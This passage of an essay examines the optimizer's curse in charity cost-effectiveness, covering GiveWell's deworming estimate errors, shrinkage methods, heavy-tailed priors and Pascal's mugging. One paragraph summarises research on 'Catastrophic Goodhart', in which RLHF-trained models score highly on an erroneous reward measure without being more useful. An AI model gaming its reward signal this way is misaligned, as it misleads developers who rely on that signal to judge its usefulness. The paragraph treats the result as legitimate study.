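An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time and picked the worse of the two leading candidates about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as taking the highest estimate. titotal then multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. This adjustment led the evaluator to choose a grounded charity 90% of the time and the better candidate 75% of the time, and it saved more lives than either other method.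 On average, the winner's adjusted estimate was about right.

These results depend on giving both types of charity the same spread of true values, as titotal points out. If the true values of the speculative charities were also four times as spread out, with a standard deviation of 400, the correct weight would be 0.8 for both types. Ranking by the raw estimates would then be right, and ignoring the speculative charities would be a serious mistake. One reader of the post thought that causes differ this much, so the curse matters less than other errors in comparing them. The simulation cannot be used to test that view, because the spread is one of its assumptions.

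### Measured errors and wrong models

Even a donor who is indifferent to risk needs to know how rough each estimate is. In *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, Moon (2025) considers a government planner who wants to maximise expected welfare and has no aversion to risk. The planner needs the error of each estimate to decide how far to shrink it. After shrinking, the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, so two policies with the same posterior mean are equally good, even if one is much riskier.

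Moon's planner can also manage without a prior at the start. Across a large set of policies, the spread of the estimates combines real differences with error:

variance of estimates = variance of true values + average variance of errors

Subtracting the error variance leaves the variance of the true values. For titotal's grounded charities, this is 12,500 − 2,500 = 10,000, which recovers the standard deviation of 100. Moon similarly estimates the whole shape of the prior, and proves that the resulting decisions can be nearly optimal even where decisions based on raw estimates are not. The method needs many comparable policies, each with a known standard error. Economists have both for job training and tax changes, but nobody has either for programmes to prevent human extinction.

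Standard errors measure noise, but a wrong model can produce the winner's curse even without noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a simple example, which can be pictured as choosing the dose of a drug. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through zero. The line predicts well, with a typical error of less than 6 points. But because it keeps rising, the analyst recommends the maximum dose and expects a benefit of 99.5 points, when the actual benefit is zero.

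New data would have corrected the estimate in Smith and Winkler's example, but it wouldn't help here because the analyst would fit the same line again. Good average accuracy doesn't help either, because searching for the best dose leads the analyst to the small region where the line is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one, yet a standard evaluation method estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Those programmes may still produce gains, and one of the teams behind the estimates has since found gains by a method that doesn't rely on the model. *Management Science* published Smith and Winkler's warning in 2006, but of the 55 papers on decisions of this kind that it published between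 2015 and 2024, 53 used the vulnerable method.

### The deworming estimate

A DALY, or disability-adjusted life-year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and health economists compare programmes by the cost of preventing one. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation, estimated that treating children for soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per DALY, and ranked only hygiene promotion higher. Crouch's 2010 calculation, which allowed for a charity wasting 26% of its budget, started from almost exactly this figure.

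GiveWell investigated the estimate partly because it ranked so high and partly because another study had put the cost at $280. It corresponded with six scholars over several months and eventually obtained the spreadsheet. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) describes five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the published figure.

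Nearly all of the claimed benefit came from one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm infection (ascariasis). For Latin America, the spreadsheet listed 45,060 cases among 208,530 children aged 5 to 14, or about 22%. But 45,060 was the number of children at risk, only 5% of whom have the symptom, and it was out of a million children, not 208,530. The correct share was about 0.23%. The spreadsheet also gave the impairment a weight of 0.463, on a scale where death is 1, because someone had swapped two entries in an official list. The correct weight was 0.024, the same as for anaemia. Together, these mistakes overstated the burden of this symptom by a factor of about 1,850.

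A rough check would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet's inputs implied that this one symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among children in Latin America, while the official worldwide figure for all of the worm's symptoms was 915,000. The chapter containing the estimate had 18 authors, including many leading experts, but GiveWell concluded that no specialist had independently checked the calculation.

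Some corrections raised the estimate and others lowered it. GiveWell found that correcting the weight for roundworm alone gave $23.92, and that adding the corrections to the number of cases and to a similar weight for whipworm raised this to $529. Correcting how long the symptoms of whipworm last then lowered it to $326. Including long-term effects, which the original authors had deliberately left out, lowered it again to $138. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, made a separate estimate from the references that the scholars had supplied and got $82.54. GiveWell's own best guess was $30 to $80, and it still considered deworming highly promising.

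Ranking selects for spreadsheet errors like this one in the same way that it selects for the sampling noise in Smith and Winkler's example. An error that makes a programme look 96 times better will put it near the top of a list, where donors see it, while an error in the other direction will push it too far down for them to notice. The report's estimate for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, contained a misplaced decimal point that also made treatment look 100 times cheaper. GiveWell did not have enough information to check the report's other estimates, so this case does not show how common such errors were.

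### From an 11% effect to 1.4%

GiveWell's later case for deworming relied on a randomised trial in Kenya. Researchers followed up the children about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and those who had received more deworming earned and spent more on average. Pooling the follow-ups gives an effect of 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income, or roughly 11%. GiveWell doubts that the true effect is so large, because no other trial has reproduced it and deworming seems to have had little effect on weight, test scores or years of schooling, the most plausible ways it could raise income.

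GiveWell therefore uses what is known about those routes to set a prior of about 1%. By its account, the trial raises its best guess only slightly, to about 1.4%. GiveWell divides this by the trial's estimate and calls the result, 13%, a replicability adjustment. In the normal model, this amounts to giving the trial a weight of about 4%, so the prior mostly determines the best guess. If GiveWell had started from 2% and kept the same weight, its best guess would have been 2.4% and the adjustment 22%.

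Other attempts at the same calculation show how much it depends on judgement. *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, a GiveWell working document from 2018, calculated a separate adjustment for each route by which deworming might raise income: 4% for weight gain, 14% for cognition and 16% for schooling. It used 16%, on the grounds that only one route has to work. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) averaged over several routes instead and got 8.6%. Choosing 16% rather than 8.6% changes the estimated value of deworming by a factor of about two, while taking the trial at face value would multiply GiveWell's figure by nearly eight.

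The 13% adjustment is the result of an update and should change with the evidence, although it looks like the flat discounts that Karnofsky criticised. When GiveWell later considered whether the benefit fades over time, it calculated a separate adjustment for each follow-up.

| Follow-up | Measured effect on log income or consumption | Share GiveWell keeps | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
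| 15 years | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The first measured effect is three and a half times the last, but after adjustment it is only about a quarter larger. A flat 13% adjustment to both would have kept the first three and a half times as large as the last.

### Adjusting the inputs

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell's estimates were still vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Haber proposed giving every input a probability distribution, simulating the result many times, and ranking programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, agreeing to publish more ranges. For malaria nets in Uganda, for example, its best guess was 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a 25th percentile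 of 7 and a 75th of 27. It declined to rank programmes by a low percentile because it had already made skeptical adjustments to the inputs.

GiveWell finds it easier to apply common sense to one input than to a final figure. People have some idea how much a childhood pill could plausibly raise adult income, but little idea how many times better than cash a deworming programme should be. Adjusting only the final figure would also leave GiveWell without a best guess for the effect on income and make mistakes in the inputs harder to spot. The adjustments vary with the evidence. GiveWell keeps 13% of the measured effect for deworming and 74% for vitamin A supplements, and takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because several good trials agree.

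This approach is mathematically sound if each input is a true posterior mean and the inputs are independent. The mean of their product then equals the product of their means, so the final figure is also a posterior mean, and choosing the highest one does not cause the optimizer's curse. titotal suspects that GiveWell's method still favours more uncertain programmes, because it adjusts each one without regard to how it selects among them. A correct posterior mean already allows for selection, so this bias would arise only to the extent that GiveWell's adjustments are rough guesses. GiveWell concedes that it cannot check the adjustments against true values, which it almost never observes.

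GiveWell also found inputs that it had forgotten to adjust. It had cut the estimated benefit of malaria nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. Both figures were simple averages of tests so noisy that, in many countries, the results ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell planned to move such figures toward a regional average, and thought it might have been directing too little money to Chad.

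Correcting the final figure as well would apply the same prior twice. In Karnofsky's example, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 when its error is as large as the spread of the prior. If a second analyst mistakes the 5 for a raw estimate, they will shrink it again to 2.5 without any new evidence. This mistake shrinks the roughest estimates most. In titotal's simulation, applying the weights twice would leave 64% of a grounded estimate and 4% of a speculative one, so a speculative charity would have to score 16 times as high as a grounded one to tie, when the correct multiple is four.

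Haber's percentile rule has a similar effect on estimates that someone has already adjusted. If two programmes both have a posterior mean of 10, but their standard deviations are 2 and 8, their 20th percentiles are 8.3 and 3.3. The rule therefore makes the first look more than twice as good, although a donor who wants to maximise expected good should be indifferent between them.

Anyone who wants to shrink an estimate therefore has to find out whether its inputs are measurements or considered judgements. In Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, the 0.1% chance of catastrophe is already one-fiftieth of the median in the survey they cite, so a donor who reduces it again for the same reason counts that reason twice. Their main figure for future lives includes no comparable reduction.

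### Formula or judgement

Christian Smith worked at GiveWell for two and a half years, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith accepts that Smith and Winkler's method may be excellent for an organisation with a long record of forecasts and measured results. Donors seldom have such a record, and many of the causes they consider are too new for anyone to have one. Inventing a prior doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". If asked for the chance that scientists will develop whole-brain emulation within a lifetime, Christian Smith might first think of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and compromise on 1 in 1,000. Choosing a number this way can change a cost-effectiveness estimate by a factor of a hundred.

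The essay also criticises Karnofsky for calling his method Bayesian. Christian Smith finds it odd to claim a prior yet avoid the formal calculation, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, however weak its justification. On this view, Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian suggests a mathematical method that nobody has. The objection to the label is fair, but the normal model can still guide someone who has no exact numbers for it, for instance by showing that a rougher estimate needs a larger discount.

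Amodei and Karnofsky both preferred judgement to explicit calculation in most cases, and GiveWell still gives judgement a large role. It asks what experts think of a programme and whether the people running it have a good record, and it doesn't always convert the answers into the units of its model. Karnofsky called this cluster thinking, in which a donor looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that are very uncertain, however extreme their conclusions. GiveWell argues that successful forecasters in politics and finance work in much the same way.

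One commenter on titotal's post doubted the comparison, because forecasters combine predictions while cluster thinking combines decisions. If a donor averages the predictions of several models and then maximises expected value, an extreme model still dominates. Suppose a donor gives a 1% weight to a model in which a programme is 5 million times as good as a health charity. Even if the programme is worthless in every other model, it is 50,000 times as good as the charity on average. To prevent this, the donor has to cap the extreme model's influence and justify the cap. A skeptical prior could provide a justification, but whether such a prior is itself justified is already in dispute.

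The economist Robin Hanson worried about the opposite failing. In response to Karnofsky's 2011 post, he complained of people who adjust fudge factors in their calculations, case by case, until the answer agrees with their intuition. A reader of his blog admitted to doing this at work that morning, adding adjustable factors to a spreadsheet so that it would support an investment the company had approved a year earlier. Karnofsky sympathised, but thought that relying on very rough formulas loses more in accuracy than it gains in transparency. He also understood Hanson to agree with him that the Bayesian adjustment already demands stronger evidence for stranger claims, so no separate penalty for strangeness is needed. A separate penalty would be another way of counting the prior twice.

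Sinick's work on deworming is a good argument for calculation. GiveWell could not follow the official estimate of $3.41, so it asked him to build his own from sources that its authors recommended. His figure was far higher, which seemed strange given the shared sources, and GiveWell later used the comparison to track down the errors. The suspicion that $3.41 was too low came from intuition, but finding out why, and by how much, took a spreadsheet that other people could inspect.

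The optimizer's curse also affects judgement. A donor who ranks causes by gut feeling is still choosing the highest of several noisy scores, and titotal expects the noise to be worse. Christian Smith's advice to prefer programmes that look good under many different models has the same problem. A reader pointed out that the programme that passes the most tests will also tend to have been lucky in some of them. GiveWell told another reader in 2019 that it had spent time in 2018 looking for an explicit adjustment and had found nothing promising.

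Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, a larger funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote in a comment on titotal's post that the curse was an issue there too. He gave it as one of many reasons why he still liked worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among causes that look best under different basic assumptions. This limits the damage if the top estimate is badly wrong, but does not correct the estimate. Another commenter wondered how often people privately believe that their cause is probably very good but cannot be as good as they calculated.

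## How the shape of the prior sets the size of the discount

The corrections so far have mostly assumed a normal prior, or bell curve. In Karnofsky's example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 cuts an estimate of 10 to 5 when the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1. A prior that looks similar near zero but gives extreme values more probability cuts the same estimate only to 9.8. The difference comes from the tails, the far ends of the distribution. A heavy tail thins out so slowly that extreme values stay fairly likely and can dominate the average.

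The distribution of errors has tails, as the prior does, so an extreme estimate means that either the action is extraordinary or the estimate is badly wrong. The size of the discount depends on which is more likely.

### Log-normal priors

Charities differ by multiples, so Amodei's note for GiveWell used a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value. Let τ and σ be the standard deviations of the prior and the error in natural logarithms, where a factor of ten counts as 2.3. Suppose the estimate is m times the prior median, and the error is as likely to inflate it as to deflate it. The normal formula then applies to the logarithms, and the middle of the posterior lies a fraction w of the way from the prior median to the estimate:

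w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

A fraction of a logarithm turns into a power on the ordinary scale, so

posterior median = prior median × m^w

The normal model with a prior mean of zero multiplies an estimate by w. The lognormal model instead expresses the estimate as a multiple of the prior median and raises that multiple to the power w. If w is a half, an estimate of 100 times the median shrinks to 10 times the median, and an estimate of a million times the median shrinks to 1,000 times.

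A donor who wants to maximise expected good needs the mean, which is higher than the median because the upper tail stretches much further than the lower one:

posterior mean = posterior median × e^(v/2), where v = τ²σ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The table applies both formulas to an estimate one million times the prior median, with a prior spread of one order of magnitude. All values are multiples of the prior median.

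| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before any estimate | 1 | 14 |
| Estimate with an error of one order of magnitude | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| Estimate with an error of three orders of magnitude | 4 | 43 |

A claim of a million times the typical value only triples the donor's expectation, from 14 to 43, with the larger error, but multiplies it by more than 250 with the smaller error.

Srinivasan's correction concerns the same gap between mean and median, but in the error. If "unbiased" means that the error factor averages 1, then most estimates are too low and the posterior must move up. The two means become about 14,000 and 470. But an error with a spread of three orders of magnitude can average 1 only if the typical estimate is 23 billion times too low, which is implausible for a rough calculation. Another commenter on the GiveWell post assumed that Amodei had meant the median, which is the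 more natural reading for guesswork.

Adapting Karnofsky's argument to log-normal distributions changes one conclusion, though he called the adaptation trivial. Suppose that a claim of 10^k times the median has an error of k orders of magnitude. The posterior mean then peaks at about 22 times the median, for a claim of roughly 500 times the median, and falls as the claim grows further. It approaches the prior mean, 14 times the median, rather than zero. A donor who disbelieves an extravagant claim is therefore left with their prior expectation, which under a wide log-normal prior is well above the median.

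The spread of the prior also affects where its centre should be. David Barry, a reader of the first GiveWell post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis and supposed that it lay in the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, the median charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one, the median is $260. When the $100 estimate has an error of one order of magnitude, the wide prior gives it half the weight and the narrow prior gives it only 6%. The posterior median is still worse under the wide prior, at about $670 compared with $245, because with the top 5% fixed, a wider distribution makes the typical charity less cost-effective.

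Ord thought a log-normal prior was useful for health programmes but not exactly right. Some programmes do harm, but a log-normal distribution cannot include negative values. Others save more money than they cost, which makes their benefit per dollar infinite. He thought it was the wrong distribution altogether for Pascal's mugging and for the cases in his paper on flawed arguments.

### Power laws and Karnofsky's test

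Carl Shulman objected that the tails of a normal distribution are far too thin for the good that charities do, and he doubted log-normal tails as well. Karnofsky replied on his second GiveWell post with a test that does not depend on a particular distribution. He asked whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior if it does, and "major strange and problematic implications" if it does not. He called this an intuition and had not proved it.

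Normal and log-normal priors both pass for large enough X. Power laws can pass or fail. In a power law with minimum value b,

P(value ≥ X) = (b ÷ X)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly the tail thins. Values ten times as large are 100 times as rare if α is 2, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5. The test is whether α is greater than 1.

The same threshold determines whether the prior has a finite average. If b = 10 and the exponent is exactly 1, values from 10 to 100 add about 23 to the average, and each later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite when the exponent is below 1, because each range adds more than the one before. The additions shrink only when the exponent is above 1, and the average is then αb ÷ (α − 1).

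An example with an exponent of 1.5 shows how skeptical such a prior is. If the least effective charity saves 10 lives per million dollars, the average charity saves 30. The chance that a charity saves at least 1,000, roughly what an advocate might claim for international aid, is (1/100)^1.5, or one in a thousand. The chance that it saves at least 100,000, as an advocate of work on existential risk might claim, is one in a million.

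A prior of one in a million is less prohibitive than it sounds. For a charity that would save 100,000 lives if its claims are true, a 1% chance that they are true gives the same expected value as certainly saving 1,000. To get from one in a million to 1%, a donor needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as probable if the claims are true as if they are false. Some of this evidence is easy to get. Most charities in the million don't attempt anything that could have such an effect, so learning what a charity works on rules out most of them. People also routinely overcome long odds. A traveller who recognises a friend in a foreign city has good reason to believe it, although the prior odds against that person being the friend were perhaps billions to one.

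How much evidence the donor needs depends heavily on the exponent. A likelihood ratio of about 250 is enough when the exponent is 1.1, but the donor needs a ratio of a million when it is 2.

### A flat discount after all

Karnofsky criticised people who multiply every estimate by the same round percentage. Under a power-law prior, this can be the right method. On a logarithmic scale, the probability density of a power law falls exponentially, by the same factor for every step. Multiplying an exponential by a bell curve gives the same bell curve, moved down by a fixed distance. If the error has a fixed spread σ in natural logarithms, the posterior mean of any estimate far above the minimum is therefore

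estimate × e^(−(α − ½)σ²)

With an exponent of 1.5, the discount leaves 27% of an estimate whose error is half an order of magnitude, and 0.5% of one whose error is a full order of magnitude. For a given error, the percentage is the same however large the estimate is.

The next table compares this power law with the earlier log-normal prior, whose spread is one order of magnitude. Both priors have a median of 1, and the estimate's error is one order of magnitude throughout.

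| Estimate | Posterior mean, log-normal prior | Posterior mean, power-law prior (exponent 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 119 | 12 |
| 1 million | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 119,000 | 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 3.8 million | 5 billion |

The power law discounts the smallest claim more than the log-normal prior does, because it puts more of its probability near the minimum. When estimates are rougher, it can discount larger claims more as well. If the error is three orders of magnitude, the claim of a million shrinks to 43 under the log-normal prior and to about 3 under the power law. A heavy tail guarantees a smaller discount only for claims that are large enough relative to their error.

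We can seldom tell from data which curve to use. Daniel (2019), in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, quotes a finding that the distributions of books, cities, wars and citations could plausibly be either power laws or log-normals. The two priors in the table give similar probabilities, one in a billion and one in two billion, to a value a million times the median. Telling them apart there would take an enormous sample, yet their posterior means for a claim of a trillion differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

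When a donor averages over the two priors, even a small initial probability on the power law can largely determine the result. Suppose the donor is 90% confident in the log-normal prior and 10% confident in the power law. An estimate of a trillion is about ten times as probable under the power law, so the donor should become slightly more confident in the power law than in the log-normal. The posterior mean is then about 2.7 billion, more than half of what it would be under the power law alone.

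### All-or-nothing bets

A smooth curve with one peak is a poor description of claims that leave little room for intermediate values. If a charity announces a safe and effective HIV vaccine at $20 a dose, it is probably mistaken or lying, but if the claim is true, it is one of the best charities in the world. The possibility that it has a mediocre vaccine at $4,000 a dose hardly matters.

A hypothetical charity wants to develop metawidgets, a technology nobody understands yet. A donation has a 49.99% chance of achieving nothing because metawidgets are impossible, a 50% chance of achieving 1 unit of good because they are modestly useful, and a 0.01% chance of achieving 100 units because they cure a major disease. The modest possibility contributes 0.5 units to the expected value and the extreme one contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1.

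An analyst now studies metawidgets. Half the time the analysis gives the true value, and otherwise it gives one of the three values at random. If the true value is 100, the chance that the analysis gives 100 is ½ + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds. If the true value is 0 or 1, the chance is one sixth. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which changes the ratio of the contributions from the values 1 and 100 from 50:1 to 50:4. An estimate of 100 raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54.

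The extreme possibility would contribute as much as the modest one if the likelihood ratio reached 50, which would require the analysis to find the true value about 94% of the time. A larger prize could have the same effect. If the best case were worth a million and still had a 0.01% chance, it would contribute 100 before any analysis. An all-or-nothing prior resists large claims only if it gives larger prizes smaller probabilities. It then has its own tail, to which Karnofsky's test applies.

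In this form, the argument for work on existential risk requires only a very small probability that the estimate behind it is right. The hypothetical $10 million programme looked 5 million times as good as a health charity when future lives counted. If the programme is worth nothing when that estimate is wrong, a one-in-5-million chance that the estimate is right makes its expected value equal to the charity's.

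Karnofsky accepted that a catastrophe either happens or does not, but his prior covers the expected value of an action, which an analyst can misjudge by any factor. Someone who guesses that a programme removes one ten-thousandth of a risk may have overstated its effect by a factor of ten or ten thousand, even if the programme does some good. He therefore thought log-normal distributions more reasonable for existential risk than Ord did. The all-or-nothing model suits a step that either works or fails, such as a proposed safety method that may have a fatal flaw, but not a guessed percentage.

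### When the estimate conflicts with the prior

Karnofsky's estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is an example of prior-data conflict, and the tails of the prior determine how the conflict is resolved. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), a guide to building priors from earlier studies, a standard light-tailed prior always produces a compromise between the prior and the data, however badly they disagree, but a heavy-tailed prior is more or less discarded when the conflict is serious.

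Several statisticians recommend heavy tails for this reason. Fúquene and Betancourt Canizales (2011), in *Heavy tailed priors*, used them to estimate proportions in small areas from surveys, where the estimate for an unusual area might otherwise shrink too far toward those of its neighbours. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, adds that the heavy-tailed prior should lead to much the same conclusions as the normal prior it replaces whenever there is no conflict.

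A simple way to add a heavier tail is to mix the main prior with a small amount of a much wider one, as the 2019 guide does. The weight on the wider prior represents the chance that the earlier studies are irrelevant to the new case. The table shows this mixture for Karnofsky's example, with 99% of the weight on his prior and 1% on a normal prior ten times as wide. The last column uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails follow a power law with an exponent of 1. Half of its probability lies within 1 of zero.

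| Estimate | Error | Normal prior | Normal prior with 1% wide | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

In the top row, a 1% doubt about the prior almost eliminates the discount. Even a one-in-a-million doubt would do the same, because the estimate is billions of times as probable under the wide prior as under the narrow one. The compromise at 5 therefore holds only if it is nearly certain that the prior has exactly the right shape.

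The other rows follow Karnofsky's rule that the error equals the claim. The estimate is then always one standard deviation of error from zero, so there is no conflict and the 1% doubt has little effect. The Cauchy prior still gives a very different answer from the normal one. Under the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as the claim grows.

An exponent of 1 is exactly the boundary in Karnofsky's test, and other exponents support his intuition. When the error equals the claim, the estimate does little to distinguish a true value of X from one near zero. The adjusted value is then roughly X times the prior probability of a value that large, which is proportional to X^(1 − α) for a symmetrical power law with an exponent α below 2. Making the claim 100 times larger cuts its adjusted value to a tenth if the exponent is 1.5, but multiplies it by ten if the exponent is 0.5,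 so in that case the mugger can succeed by promising more.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Swapping the two curves reverses the result. Suppose the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error follows the Cauchy curve. The adjusted value is then 0.2 for an estimate of 10 and 0.02 for an estimate of 100. A true value of 10 is about 10^22 times less probable than a true value of zero, but an error of 10 is only about 100 times less probable than no error at all. A large error almost certainly produced the estimate, which therefore carries almost no information about the action.

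If the prior and the error are both Cauchy curves of the same width, an estimate of 10 has an adjusted value (the posterior mean) of 5, the same as with two normal curves. With normal curves, 5 is also the most plausible value, but with Cauchy curves the posterior has one peak near zero and another near 10, each almost seven times as high as the trough at 5. In the Cauchy case, the donor should therefore think that the estimate is either about right or nearly worthless.

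Light-tailed errors rule out one of Karnofsky's conclusions. If the error is normal and its standard deviation σ is the same for every claim, a higher estimate always raises the posterior mean, whatever the prior. This follows from differentiating the posterior mean with respect to the estimate, which gives

rate of change of posterior mean = posterior variance ÷ σ²

Variance is positive unless the donor is already certain, so the posterior mean must rise with the estimate. The same is true for any error of fixed shape whose log density curves downward everywhere, as the normal curve's does. Raising an estimate can lower its adjusted value, which is Karnofsky's sense of "too good to be true", only if the error has heavier tails than such a density allows or depends on the case being estimated.

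When errors depend on true values, high estimates can need a much larger discount, even if every error is normal and unbiased. Suppose true values follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Analysts measure values above 1 or below −1 perfectly, but their estimates of values in between have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Among options with estimates above some very high threshold, nearly all have true values between −1 and 1, because a big error is much more common than an equally big true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of these options approaches 1. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 at every true value, the average would keep rising.

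Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about training AI models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to score highly on a learned measure of what people want, and that measure always contains some error. To limit the damage from this error, developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring models become arbitrarily useful, but if it is heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily highly while being no more useful than the original.

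A donor who searches through thousands of causes for the highest estimate faces a similar problem. A longer search leads to better causes if errors are light-tailed and independent of true values, but it mostly finds larger errors if errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not. The deworming spreadsheet was wrong by a factor of about 96, which suggests that large errors are more common in cost-effectiveness work than a normal distribution would imply.

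### Using a normal prior where it doesn't fit

Shrinking estimates with the wrong prior can make them less accurate. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of the controlled experiments that technology companies use to test product changes. When the true effects followed a normal distribution and the prior matched it, ordinary shrinkage removed the winner's curse, as Smith and Winkler's result predicts. They then drew the true effects from distributions with increasingly heavy tails while keeping the normal prior. In the most extreme cases, the shrunken estimates were less accurate than the raw ones.

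For example, suppose the raw estimates have a standard error of 1 and an analyst halves them all. Halving an estimate cuts the variance of its error from 1 to 0.25, but adds a bias of half the true effect. The average squared error falls if the true effect is smaller than about 1.7 and rises if it is larger. For a true effect of 10, it rises from 1 to about 25. Halving helps with most experiments, but when the distribution of true effects has heavy enough tails, the few very large effects account for most of the total error.

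Their alternative widens the prior for any experiment whose estimate is large, setting its variance to

(estimate² + τ²) ÷ 4

where τ is the standard deviation of the usual prior. In Karnofsky's example, with τ and the error both equal to 1, this keeps 9.6 of an estimate of 10. The amount of shrinkage falls toward zero as the estimate grows, so the method preserves the strongest results.

Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments at Meta that had been repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error, measured against the repeats, by 12%, and the new method reduced it by 21%. The normal prior shrank the winners too much but was still better than no correction. A moderately wrong prior can therefore be useful when true effects are not too extreme. That condition is plausible for changes to a website, but much less plausible for programmes that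 might affect all future lives.

The new method would be dangerous to use on a mugger's promise. If the standard error equals the claim, the method keeps about a fifth of any large claim, so a promise of 1,000 has an adjusted value of about 200, and the mugger can raise that value by promising more. The method works at Meta because each experiment has a measured standard error that doesn't grow with the result. A large estimate from such an experiment is therefore strong evidence of a large effect, while a large number that someone made up is not.

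### Simplicity priors

Solomonoff induction, the method Yudkowsky had in mind, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If describing a world in which the mugger can kill 3^^^^3 people took 1,000 bits, its prior probability would be about 10^−301. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by 10^−301 barely reduces it. Most numbers of that size have no short description and get almost no probability, but the few that do are enough to dominate the expected value.

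The tail of such a prior thins out more slowly than any power law, so it fails Karnofsky's test completely. If we add up the possibilities in order of complexity, the expected value never converges, because a slightly longer program can always describe a payoff that dwarfs everything before it. Similar programs describe equally vast harms, so the running total can also swing between enormous gains and enormous losses. The problem affects every action, including buying malaria nets, because almost anything might have a tiny chance of affecting an immense future.

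People have proposed several responses. One is to accept the conclusion and pay, perhaps while expecting a more plausible source of vast payoffs than a man in the street to turn up. Another is to suppose that the chance of a vast good from paying cancels the chance of a vast harm. But the two would have to match almost perfectly, and there is no obvious reason they should when the mugger has promised only the good.

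A donor could also put an upper limit on how much any outcome matters. The expected value is then always finite, and a mugger eventually can't raise the value of the offer by promising more. The drawback is that lives no longer simply add up, although Bostrom's calculation assumes they do and Karnofsky's risk-neutral approach to giving also seems to require it. The limit also has to be fairly low to affect the case for reducing existential risk. A limit of 10^16 lives would exclude 3^^^^3 victims and Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, but would leave the figure of 1,000 lives per dollar for the invented programme unchanged.

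Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall as the number of people grows. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one in N of the people involved can be in that position. Anyone who seems to be in it should start with a probability of about 1/N that they are, which cancels the size of the payoff. Evidence could still overcome this penalty for a future of 10^50 lives, but it would take the equivalent of 166 independent observations, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. For 3^^^^3 lives, nobody could remember enough evidence to overcome it.

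Hanson's argument depends on a disputed theory of how people should reason about their own place in the world. A donor who gives that theory a 99% chance of being right still has a 1% chance that no penalty applies, and 1% of an astronomical payoff is astronomical. The donor could avoid this by choosing a thin-tailed prior directly, but a prior is supposed to describe the world, and wanting to avoid paying muggers is not evidence about the world. The donor needs an independent reason to think that opportunities to do a vast amount of good are as rare as a thin tail implies.

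## What could justify a skeptical prior about existential risk work

A prior has to be very skeptical to change how existential risk work ranks. A donor who counts future lives would choose the health charity over the hypothetical $10 million programme only if they put the chance that the programme's estimate is right below one in 5 million. Steven Kaas doubted that anyone could justify such a low figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, funded Kaas's critique of Karnofsky's argument, and Karnofsky replied to it in 2013.

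### Experience and reference classes

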